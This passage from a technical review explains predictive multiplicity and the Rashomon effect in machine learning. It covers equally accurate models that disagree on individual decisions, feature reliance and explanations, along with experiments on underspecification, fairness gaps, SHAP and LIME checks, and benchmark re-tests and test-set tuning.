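where F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's average error on the data, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is the margin. They use the training error. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, use the error on validation data, which suits a model chosen by validation score. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, allow several performance measures, each with its own margin.

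The lender's 720 candidates are only a small sample of the models that could belong to this set. Heilmann and colleagues consider finding every member computationally infeasible, and researchers usually approximate the set by retraining with different random starts. But for some kinds of model, such as small decision trees, software can now list all the good ones.

The margin determines which models count as equally good. In the example, a margin of 5% of the lowest error admits all three models. A margin of 1% excludes both one-feature models but still admits models with a weight on x₁ anywhere from 0.24 to 0.71. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) recommends a margin wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in deployment, since that model may have scored slightly worse than others on the available data. The same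 margin can be loose for one kind of model and strict for another. Spieker and colleagues, who predicted the actions of vehicles in driving scenes, kept every model that reached 95% of the best performance of its kind. That admitted all 100 boosted-tree models but only 32 of the 116 neural networks.

The set also depends on the model class. If the lender allows only one feature, the x₁ and x₂ models tie for best, so both belong to the set even with a margin of zero. If it allows two, both drop out at a margin of 1%, because the best model now beats them by more than that. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) instead compares every model with a fixed reference model, so a more flexible class can only add members. Screening features by correlation also restricts the class. Stated income and bank income have the same true correlation with repayment,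 0.67, so if a screen keeps only one of them, which one it keeps is a matter of chance.

Finally, noise in the outcome brings scores closer together. If u had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the one-feature models would have an error of 0.101 against 0.058 for the two-feature model. That is 75% worse, which would put them outside any reasonable margin, but they would still disagree about the same 14% of borrowers. For a yes/no outcome, if random events flip a share ρ of the labels, a model's error rate changes from L to (1 − 2ρ)L + ρ, so the gap between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. With 20% of labels flipped, a gap of one percentage point becomes 0.6 points, and more models fit within a fixed margin.

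### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues call a problem's capacity to support good models with conflicting predictions "predictive multiplicity", and measure it in two ways. Both start from a deployed model h₀ and its Rashomon set:

- **Ambiguity** is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set gives a different prediction from h₀.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of predictions that would change if the lender replaced h₀ with a single other model from the set.

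Suppose the lender deploys the two-feature model. Switching to the x₁ model would change the sign of the prediction for 7% of borrowers, and switching to the x₂ model would change it for a different 7%. Among these three models, the discrepancy is therefore 7%, the largest share of predictions that a single switch would change. The ambiguity is 14%, the share of borrowers who could object that another good model would have treated them differently.

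Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 cases, in four groups of 25, where the best possible linear classifier gets 75 right. Four classifiers achieve this, each wrong about a different group, so the choice of classifier determines which 25 cases are misclassified. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. For every case, at least two of the classifiers disagree, so the ambiguity is 100%.

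They also prove an upper limit:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error rate of h₀) + margin

When two models disagree about a yes/no outcome, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If one model has a 20% error rate and the margin is one point, the other can have an error rate of up to 21%, so the discrepancy could be as high as 41%. The example with four classifiers reaches this limit. Models can therefore disagree most when outcomes are hard to predict, but experiments are needed to show how much real models do disagree.

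Marx and colleagues compute ambiguity for linear classifiers by taking each person in turn, searching for the most accurate classifier that reverses that person's prediction, and checking whether its error falls within the margin. That classifier would probably interest an applicant contesting a refusal. The lender could instead count disagreements among its 720 candidates, which takes less computation but gives only a lower bound on ambiguity, because the candidates may not include the models that disagree most.

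*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that models can also make identical yes/no decisions and still assign the same person conflicting risks. An analyst has to decide how large a difference counts as a conflict, which could be 5 percentage points in one application and 30 in another. In the income example, the difference between the two one-feature predictions has a standard deviation of 0.41, compared with 0.95 for the predictions themselves, so many borrowers get two predictions with the same sign but quite different sizes.

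### Model class reliance

Good models can also disagree about which features matter. Fisher and colleagues measure a single model's dependence on a feature by scrambling the feature, so that each person gets someone else's value:

model reliance = error with the feature scrambled / ordinary error

A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and 2 means that scrambling the feature's values doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value among all models in the Rashomon set.

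| Model | Error | Reliance on x₁ | Reliance on x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated income only | 1.091 | 2.67 | 1 |
| Bank income only | 1.091 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Both | 1.048 | 1.48 | 1.48 |

If the set includes every linear model at least as accurate as the one-feature models, each feature's importance ranges from 1 to about 2.7. A lender that reports stated income as the most important feature has described its own model correctly, but another good model ignores stated income.

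According to Fisher and colleagues, if the top of the range is low, no good model relies much on the feature, and the analyst can drop it with little loss in performance. If the bottom is high, every good model relies heavily on it. Their definition also works for groups of features. In the example, scrambling both incomes together gives a range of about 2.4 to 3.1, so every good model relies heavily on income information, though not necessarily on any particular source. "Your income was too low" is therefore a safer explanation than "your stated income was too low".

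Estimating the range also creates a selection problem. The model with the highest measured reliance may have the largest measurement error, or may fit well only in this sample, just as the highest validation score is partly luck. Fisher and colleagues prove bounds that account for this, but concede that the resulting intervals are too wide to be practical, and use resampling instead. They leave open how to compute the range for complex model classes such as neural networks.

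### Why validation can't break the tie

Suppose the lender compares the two one-feature models by validation. Their true errors are identical, so each gets the better score half the time, whether the lender has 1,000 loans or 10 million. More data shrinks the difference between their scores, but chance still determines which model scores better. Marx and colleagues make the same point about cross-validation, AIC and BIC, the last two being common scores that penalise a model for its size. Analysts use these tie-breakers to improve predictions on new cases, but choosing among the tied models can't improve predictions when they all predict new cases equally well.

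Validation can separate the two-feature model from the others. If the weights were known exactly, it would beat a given one-feature model in 95% of validation sets of about 270 cases. Its lower average error then gives the lender a reason to choose it. An applicant who asks why stated income counts against her probably wants a different kind of reason. She may want to know whether the lender can verify the figure, whether she can correct it, or whether it affects repayment at all. The average error on past loans doesn't measure any of these things. In the example, neither measured income affects repayment, which depends only on z and luck.

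We also can't tell from past loans how the models would perform after a change. If applicants started to state their incomes carelessly, so that the variance of e₁ rose from 0.1 to 1, the error of the stated-income model would rise from 1.09 to 1.83. The two-feature model's error would rise to 1.25, and the bank-income model's would stay at 1.09. Before the change, no validation score would distinguish the stated-income model from the bank-income model.

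The lender can choose among the tied models by another standard, such as fairness or ease of checking. Marx and colleagues support this when the standard is a genuine goal and not just a way to break the tie. Many models may still remain. On one dataset for predicting rearrest, Marx and colleagues broke ties by the gap in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups, and found 102 competing models within 1% of the best on that criterion as well. Heilmann and colleagues regard a choice within the Rashomon set as arbitrary if it rests only on performance.

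### Does a large Rashomon set contain a simple model?

Breiman thought that accurate models generally had to be complex, and called this the Occam dilemma. He graded random forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues that Breiman's own Rashomon effect removes the dilemma for many problems, because if a great many models are about equally good, some are likely to be simple.

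The mathematical argument comes from Semenova and colleagues:

1. Take a complex class of models and a simpler class inside it. For example, the complex class could be all linear models and the simpler one scorecards with a few whole-number weights.
2. Assume that the simple class approximates the complex one, so that every complex model has a simple model within some distance δ.
3. Assume that the loss is smooth, so that similar models have similar errors. A model well inside the margin is then surrounded by a ball of other good models.
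4. If the ball has a radius of at least δ, it contains a simple model, which is therefore also good.

Semenova and colleagues also give a cruder version of the argument, which shows why the size of the Rashomon set matters. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of a model class that belongs to the Rashomon set. If the ratio is 1% for the complex class, and the simple class is like 500 random draws from it, the chance that no simple model is in the set is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the ratio is 1 in 100,000, that chance is 99.5%. They acknowledge that the assumption of random draws is artificial, because people don't design scorecards by drawing models at random.

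A guarantee about new cases also requires the set to be large when measured by true error, which nobody can compute. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest an indirect sign that the set is large, which is that several different algorithms perform similarly on the same data without overfitting. The similar scores of the lender's boosted trees (0.781) and logistic regression (0.779) would be such a sign.

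Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, tried to explain why the condition might often hold. Label noise makes a model's measured error more variable, which widens the gap between training and validation performance. An analyst who sees this gap in cross-validation moves to a simpler class, where a larger fraction of the models are good. When they added label noise to four real datasets, cross-validation chose shallower decision trees. On 19 datasets, simpler classes had larger Rashomon ratios. They aimed to show that each step is reasonable in some natural setting, and did not try to prove it in general. The selection procedure is part of this explanation because the analyst moves to the simpler class in response to validation scores.

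Rudin also cites early evidence from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. He replied to Breiman's paper that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm for noisy data in tables. They disagree partly about what "simple" means. Rudin includes any model that fits on a sheet of paper, such as a carefully optimised decision tree or a sum of curves, one for each feature. She thinks Breiman had in mind only linear models and the trees that 1980s software could find.

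Rudin limits the claim to problems with noisy outcomes. In vision and language tasks without that noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, very complex networks far outperform simple models. Many networks can reach similar accuracy on these tasks from different random starts while no simple model comes close, so having many good models does not guarantee that one of them is simple. The argument requires a region of good models wide enough to include simple ones. Even where a simple model exists, finding it can be computationally hard, although Rudin reports that software now finds accurate small trees within minutes, even for large datasets.

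A simple model makes it much easier for a lender to tell an applicant what rule it uses, which matters for whether the law should require such models. But she can't learn from the model why the lender chose that rule. Anyone can read all three one-line income models in full, yet the choice between stated income and bank income is still arbitrary.

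## Experiments: how equally accurate models differ

The stated-income and bank-income models disagree on 14% of borrowers, but that figure comes from invented measurement errors. To find out how much equally accurate real models differ, researchers train many models on the same data and check that their accuracy is about the same. They then compare the models' decisions, their errors on particular groups and the features they rely on.

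The easiest way to get such a collection is to train one model repeatedly and change only the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. In a neural network, the seed typically determines the initial weights and the order of the training cases, neither of which would justify a decision such as refusing a loan.

### Equal validation scores, unequal stress tests

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) reported an influential early set of these experiments in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that predict held-out data equally well.

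Researchers had often blamed failures after deployment on a misleading clue in the training data. One skin-lesion classifier, for example, relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every accurate model would learn to use the ink, so retraining would reproduce the fault. Underspecification instead predicts that two training runs can produce models with the same validation score, one of which works well after deployment and one of which doesn't, because the training data don't fully determine what a model learns.

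D'Amour and colleagues looked for this pattern by retraining models with small arbitrary changes and confirming that the validation scores stayed close. They then ran stress tests, which measure performance under conditions the validation data did not represent. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger and more accurate model. The stress tests used heavily distorted ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, a separate collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

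| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, undistorted | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on undistorted ones. A copy two standard deviations above the average would get 24.5% of the pixelated images right, and one two standard deviations below would get 14.9%. An analyst could not have used validation scores to pick the better copy, because the scores had no detectable correlation with accuracy on the distorted images. Validation scores were somewhat useful for predicting accuracy on ObjectNet, at least for BiT, where the rank correlation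 between the two was 0.47.

Another case involves correlation screening with linear models instead of neural networks. A polygenic risk score is a linear model that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Some variants occur together so often that analysts can hardly tell from the data which one matters, so they group the variants into clusters and keep one from each, usually by a standard rule. D'Amour and colleagues used records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 scores that predict eye pressure, each with a different choice of representatives. All 1,000 did about equally well on British test participants, and the standard rule did slightly better than random choices. Among participants classed as "non-British", performance varied far more, and the standard rule had no advantage. The rank correlation between a score's performance in the two groups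 was only 0.135. Keeping stated income and dropping bank income in the lender's screen is the same kind of choice.

The table exaggerates the variation that a user would see on milder problems, because the distortions were severe and nobody would deploy a classifier that gets 10% of blurred images right. Small subgroups also produce variation by chance. When D'Amour and colleagues retrained a classifier of skin conditions ten times, its accuracy seemed to vary more within some skin types than overall. A permutation test attributed most of this to small samples and found a systematic difference for only one of the four skin types tested, with a p-value of 0.03. Four tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 11% of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

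Later experiments have confirmed that retraining alone can change how a model behaves. They also found that the size of the change depends heavily on the data, the kind of model and what the researchers count as a difference.

### Errors on men and women

Models with the same overall score can make their errors on different groups of people. Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* with CheXNet, a neural network for detecting 14 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays. They trained it 50 times with identical settings and starting weights, so the 50 models differed only in the order of their training images.

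The AUC for any one abnormality hardly changed between models. The largest difference between the best and worst models was 0.023, for masses. Forde and colleagues then set a cut-off for each model and measured its true positive rate, the share of real cases that it detects, separately for men and women. For one abnormality, the gap between the sexes varied by 22.6 percentage points across models. A hospital that chose among these models by AUC would also determine the size of that gap without checking it.

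Part of this variation may not recur with new patients. The study covers abnormalities with more than 50 test examples for each sex. For an abnormality near that minimum, a single extra detection would raise the true positive rate by about two points. Forde and colleagues also set each model's cut-off separately, to give the best balance of missed cases and false alarms on the training data. Two models that rank patients almost identically can have quite different detection rates if their cut-offs differ. A hospital would face the same problem, though, since it can't use a model without a cut-off.

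Later work may explain why the order of the data matters so much. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a model's fairness score depended heavily on the cases in its most recent training updates, regardless of what came before. If the same is true here, the gap between men and women partly reflects which images happened to come last.

Forde and colleagues also show how the choice of measure can decide the winner. They take three hypothetical cancer detectors from an earlier survey:

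| Detector | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A₁ | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| A₂ | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| A₃ | 86% | 86% | 86% |

In the survey, most people chose A₁ as the fairest skin cancer detector, apparently because it was the most accurate. But if the disease were breast cancer, which is far more common in women, A₂ might miss fewer cases. Selecting by overall accuracy would still return A₁, so whoever chose that measure in effect chose A₁ too, probably without thinking of it as a choice between patients.

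### Decisions about individuals

An applicant refused a loan will care less about group averages than about whether another good model would have accepted her. The best recent evidence on this kind of question comes from *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), which studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases, trained new models on about 10,000 of them, and tested the models on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Of those people, 29% returned to prison for a new offence within five years.

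Their models were scorecards, which give each of 43 features a whole number of points and predict reoffending if the total passes a cut-off. They ran the search from ten random starts. From each start, they kept scorecards whose training error was within one percentage point of the best one found and whose error rates differed least between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. This gave them 78 scorecards, each of which they considered plausible to deploy.

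The points for each feature varied widely between scorecards, but the predictions were mostly the same. Two scorecards picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 scorecards agreed for nearly 70% of people.

Singh and Castillo compared this with the lowest average agreement that the error rates allow. If r out of K scorecards are wrong about a person, then r(K − r) pairs of scorecards disagree about that person. The total number of disagreements is highest when everyone is misjudged by about the same number of scorecards, as in the example from Marx and colleagues, where four classifiers each misjudge a different quarter of the cases. Singh and Castillo's ordinary scorecards, fitted without the search for equal error rates, were wrong about 35% of the test group. If the 78 scorecards had a similar error rate, their average agreement could have been as low as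 about 54%. They agreed much more often than that because they tended to be wrong about the same people, and they disagreed mainly about people whose totals were close to the cut-off.

So a large number of good models doesn't always mean individual decisions are arbitrary. Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements may have made the scorecards agree more, since every scorecard had to treat groups similarly and could never lower someone's risk because of an unfavourable fact. Studies without such requirements, including several on American rearrest data, have often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo's results also cover only one prison system and one simple kind of model, and their search may have missed equally good scorecards that disagree with all 78.

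In this study, a random pair of scorecards disagreed about 9% of the time, but about 30% of people had at least one scorecard that disagreed with the rest. The second figure is what Marx and colleagues defined as ambiguity, which can rise but not fall as more models are added. Comparing disagreement rates from different experiments therefore requires knowing which measure each experiment used and how many models it included.

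Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, report ambiguity, so their figures belong beside the 30%. They asked which part of a neural network's random training makes the most difference. For each of five standard datasets, they trained pools of 100 networks in which they varied one thing at a time:

- the initial weights
- the order of the training cases
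- dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them

In another pool, all three varied together, as in ordinary training. The researchers then kept the networks whose test accuracy was within a given margin of the best, trying ten margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, ambiguity reached about 50%, although each network misclassified only 14% of the photographs and the networks' overall accuracy typically differed by less than half a percentage point. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing pictures, ambiguity mostly stayed below 20%. Ten categories allow more ways to disagree than a yes/no prediction does, which is another reason not to compare these numbers too closely with those from the prison study.

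On the three datasets without photographs, changing the initial weights generally caused the most disagreement, even though it left the fewest networks within the margin. In recognising spoken letters, for example, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 1.7 points when the initial weights changed and about 1 point when only the order or the dropout did, so fewer networks came close to the best one, but those that did disagreed more. Counting the good models a search found is therefore a poor way for an auditor to judge how much they disagree.

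Apicella and colleagues chose which networks to keep by their accuracy on the same test data they used to measure disagreement, so some networks were probably kept by luck. They also used one kind of network for tables and another for images, so they acknowledge that they can't say whether the data or the network explains the contrast between tables and images. The study is still under peer review.

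Adjustments made after training can also affect how much models disagree. Calibration, a common last step, corrects a model's probabilities so that about 20% of people given a 20% risk of default do default. In nine credit datasets, Cavus (2026, *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability*) found that calibration reduced disagreement between models when their probabilities were initially badly off. When the probabilities were already good, calibration could increase both the disagreement and the error in the probabilities, especially with flexible methods fitted to few cases. Calibration could therefore reverse some of the lender's decisions, and the model selection record may not mention it.

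### Explanations in ordinary AutoML runs

SHAP is a widely used feature attribution method. It takes the difference between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the features. Each feature's share is the change in the prediction when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

If equally accurate models rely on different features, their SHAP values should differ too. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *X-Hacking*, checked this on 23 public datasets, all with a yes/no outcome and features in a table. For each dataset they did the following:

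1. Train a random forest with default settings as a baseline, and find its top feature, the one with the largest average SHAP value (ignoring the sign).
2. Run auto-sklearn, an AutoML program, for one hour with accuracy as its only goal.
3. Keep the models that were more accurate than the baseline, and compute their SHAP values.
4. Count how many of these models no longer had the baseline's top feature among their top three.

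In about a third of the datasets, all of the more accurate models ranked the baseline's top feature among their top three, while in a similar share almost all of them ranked it lower than third. Sharma and colleagues link this difference to redundancy among the features, such as stated income and bank income.

A feature can also stay important while its apparent effect changes direction. In a heart disease dataset, height ranked high in the baseline model, where its relation to predicted risk was positive or absent. The relation was negative in several models with higher accuracy. A doctor who saw only the top-ranked model might conclude that being tall protects the heart, but could have concluded the opposite from the next one.

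The search had no information about explanations, so these shifts are what an honest analyst would get from an ordinary AutoML run. (People can also search on purpose for an accurate model that gives the explanation they want.)

The counts may be a poor measure of arbitrariness, though. The models had to outperform the baseline but did not have to perform equally well. A random forest with default settings may be easy to beat, and where almost every better model had a different top feature, the baseline may have relied on the wrong one. That would be a reason to trust the better models. An hour's search is also weak evidence that the top feature is stable in the datasets where it never changed. Sharma and colleagues estimated the SHAP values from samples of 100 cases, so some of the changes in rank may come from the estimates rather than the models.

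### When the explanation method is at fault

Different attributions for two models can mean that the models work differently, or that the attributions are inaccurate for at least one of them. The two one-feature income models should have different attributions because each ignores the feature the other uses.

The correct attributions for real models are unknown, but researchers can still change a feature and observe the prediction. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) does this with SHAP and LIME. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for similar cases. The term "metamorphic testing" comes from software testing, where it means checking whether a program's output changes as expected when its input changes, which is useful when the correct output is unknown.

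They trained 85 models of many kinds on each of two datasets, Californian house prices and red wine quality. They kept those with a squared error within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for the houses and 27 for the wine. Then they shifted one feature at a time for 50 test cases and counted how often the predictions failed to behave as the attributions implied.

| How the check failed | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
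| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shifting the top feature did not move the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Two models had the same top feature, but shifting it did not move both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Two models had different top features, but did not respond to those features accordingly | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few pairs |
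| The sizes of the top two attributions did not match the sizes of the changes in prediction | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The attributions usually pointed to features that mattered, since the first two rows are well below what random attributions would give. The third row is the important one for comparing models. When SHAP gave two models different top features, each model was more sensitive to its own top feature in only 24% of cases for the houses and 34% for the wine. Guessing would give roughly 25%. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations within a set of good models often come from the explanation method rather than the models.

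Agreement between explanations was no more reliable. LIME gave almost every pair of models the same top feature. On the wine data, this held for all 27 models in practically every test case, although some were random forests and others were boosted trees. SHAP found different top features in 10% to 12% of pairs. Either one feature dominates or LIME's simple approximation hides real differences, and the tests don't establish which. An auditor who ran only LIME might conclude that the lender's choice of model made no difference.

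The conclusion about SHAP needs some caution too. All the models that Spieker and colleagues kept were built from decision trees, whose predictions change in steps, so a small shift in even an important feature may change nothing. Shifting one feature while holding the others fixed can also produce cases that never occur, such as a wine with an impossible chemistry. In addition, SHAP was not designed to predict the effect of one particular shift. Some of the failures in the third row may therefore reflect a mismatch between the test and the attribution rather than an error in either. The models also rarely disagreed over the top feature on these two datasets, so that row is based on a small share of the pairs. The tests are worth repeating on the datasets where Sharma and colleagues saw almost every top feature change.

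Other experiments do find real differences between models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to rate how similar two sentences are, varying only the random seeds. The versions did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and those of people. D'Amour and colleagues then compared each version's ratings of how similar "a doctor is walking" is to the same sentence about a woman and about a man, and repeated this for many professions. In some versions, the difference between the two ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with the actual share of women in each profession, and in others only 0.3. This test measures the change in output directly, without an explanation method that could distort it, so it shows that the versions depended on gender stereotypes to different degrees.

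Apicella and colleagues took pairs of networks that gave the same label to the same case and used four attribution methods, not including SHAP or LIME, to compare their most relevant features. On tabular data, the features overlapped least when the networks had started from different weights. The pattern was similar for all four methods, so a quirk of one method is unlikely to explain it. The researchers note that low overlap doesn't prove that two networks compute their answers differently.

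If two equally accurate models get different attributions, an auditor should change the features in question and see whether the models respond differently before concluding that the models themselves differ.

### How common close rivals are

Every experiment above starts with a collection of good models that the researchers made for the purpose, which is easy to do on public data. Cavus had an AutoML program train up to 20 models on each of his nine credit datasets, and between 45% and 100% of them came within 5% of the best AUC. But that margin is generous. If the best AUC is 0.781, a 5% margin includes models down to 0.742, and a lender might well reject a model over a drop of that size. The share would presumably be smaller with a margin of 0.002, which was the lead of the lender's boosted trees over the logistic regression.

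These experiments can't show how often the models now in use had alternatives that were about as accurate. The researchers chose the datasets, the margins and the number of models, and nobody drew a random sample of deployed systems and re-examined the searches behind them. Most of the experiments also vary much less than a real search does. Changing the seed leaves the features, model type and outcome definition the same, while the lender's analyst may change all three in an afternoon. The measured rates of disagreement could therefore be too low for real searches, or too high if organisations tend to end up with models that are clearly better than the alternatives.

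RisCanvi, the one deployed system in these studies, did worse than the ordinary scorecards of Singh and Castillo on balanced accuracy but better on plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for people who reoffended and for people who did not, so guessing gives 50%. On the people released in 2019, RisCanvi had a balanced accuracy of 55.3%, while the scorecards averaged 70.0%, though they had the advantage of roughly ten times as many training cases. RisCanvi's plain accuracy was higher, at 71.5% against 64.6%, because it predicted that most people would not reoffend and most did not.

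## Re-tests of benchmarks, competitions and research agents

A validation score can leave much about a model undetermined, and it can also be too high. In the worst case, an analyst who keeps revising models in response to scores on the same held-out data can push the winning score far above the winner's true accuracy. Researchers measure how much this happens in practice by re-testing winning models on data that wasn't used to choose them.

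### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been measuring image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for almost ten years, and many had tuned hyperparameters on the same images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for each benchmark by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and two of the researchers labelled them. For ImageNet, they used 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to pick out the correctly labelled ones. They then ran a decade's worth of models on the new images.

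Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Some of the results:

| Model | Old test set | New test set | Old rank | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
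| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues split each model's drop into three parts:

- the adaptivity gap, which is how much repeated tuning on the old test set has inflated the old score
- the distribution gap, which is how much harder the new images are
- the sampling error of the new score

With 10,000 images, the 95% margin for sampling error is at most about one point, far too small to explain the drop. Separating the effect of repeated tuning from that of harder images requires comparing models. If years of tuning had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. On CIFAR-10 they lost the least, and each extra point on the old test set went with 1.69 extra points on the new one, compared with 1.11 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute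 the drop to slightly harder images. When they kept only the easiest photographs they had collected, the ImageNet scores returned almost exactly to their old level.

The slopes are weaker evidence against adaptive overfitting than they seem, because a model at 98.4% accuracy has little room to fall. The best CIFAR-10 network's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of random features less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The order of the models is better evidence, because it barely changed and is the same whether they are ranked by accuracy or by error rate.

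Models whose scores were well apart kept their order on the new images, but the order changed at the top of the ImageNet list, where 0.4 points had separated first place from fourth. The old winner came third, and the model that had been fourth came first. The lender's two leading candidates, at 0.781 and 0.779, are about as close.

Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner comparison because their two test sets normally come from the same source, so harder data are a less likely explanation for a drop in scores. One set determines the public leaderboard that competitors see while they work, and the other determines the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions. Bertran, Roth and Wu summarise the result as little evidence of substantial overfitting in *What Fits (Into Few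 Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026).

### Why reuse did so little damage

Horia Mania and colleagues offered one reason in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019): competing models mostly make the same predictions. If two models are equally accurate, and one is right and the other wrong on a share d of the n test cases, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(d/n). With 10,000 cases, two models with 80% accuracy and independent errors would differ in this way on 32% of cases, giving a standard error of 0.57 points. If they differ on only 5% of cases, it is 0.22 points. A thousand similar models therefore behave like a much smaller number of independent ones. The same effect reduced the selection bias for candidates with correlated errors.

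Having more classes also reduces overfitting to a reused test set, as Vitaly Feldman and colleagues showed in 2019. Blum and Hardt's boosting attack collects random lists of labels that happen to score above chance. With 10,000 cases and two classes, the score of a random list has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it is 0.03 points, so the lists the attack collects beat chance by much less. Learning that a label is wrong is also less useful when 999 others remain.

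Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt (2019) modeled "natural analysts", who give most weight to recent results and stay anchored to their earlier choices. These analysts adapt to the scores, but much less cleverly than an attacker would.

The lender's 720 candidates are probably similar, which helps, but the lender predicts a yes/no outcome, so it doesn't have the protection that comes from having many classes.

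### Tuning on the test set on purpose

In old benchmarks, nobody knows exactly how much tuning took place. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, did the forbidden tuning themselves under controlled conditions. Each of their runs went as follows:

1. Split the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 hyperparameter settings at random and train a model with each.
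3. Pick one model by validation score and one by test score.
4. Subtract the first model's test accuracy from the second's. The difference is the inflation.

They did 30 such runs for each of eight network architectures on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total. The table shows three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Average inflation, lowest to highest architecture | Runs with no inflation |
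| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simple artificial signals) | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 41% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 13% |

The inflation was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, but this was almost guaranteed, because the model with the highest test score can never have a lower test score than the other one. The inflation was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and in almost all of the runs without inflation, selecting by either score gave the same settings. Fregonara and colleagues also re-tested the CIFAR-10 models on Recht and colleagues' new test set. The two picks did equally well there to within noise, so the models chosen by test score had only been luckier on the original test set.

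The eight architectures ranked in the same order under both methods on three of the five benchmarks. On each of the other two, one adjacent pair with nearly equal scores swapped places, but the top architecture stayed the same. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set does little harm to a comparison if everyone does it, and they encourage researchers to report it openly.

If only one team tunes on the test set, it can distort the ranking. On MRPC, the language model DeBERTa came first with 86.2% when tuned on validation data, ahead of RoBERTa with 86.0%. A RoBERTa team that tuned on the test set would have reported 87.1% and taken first place.

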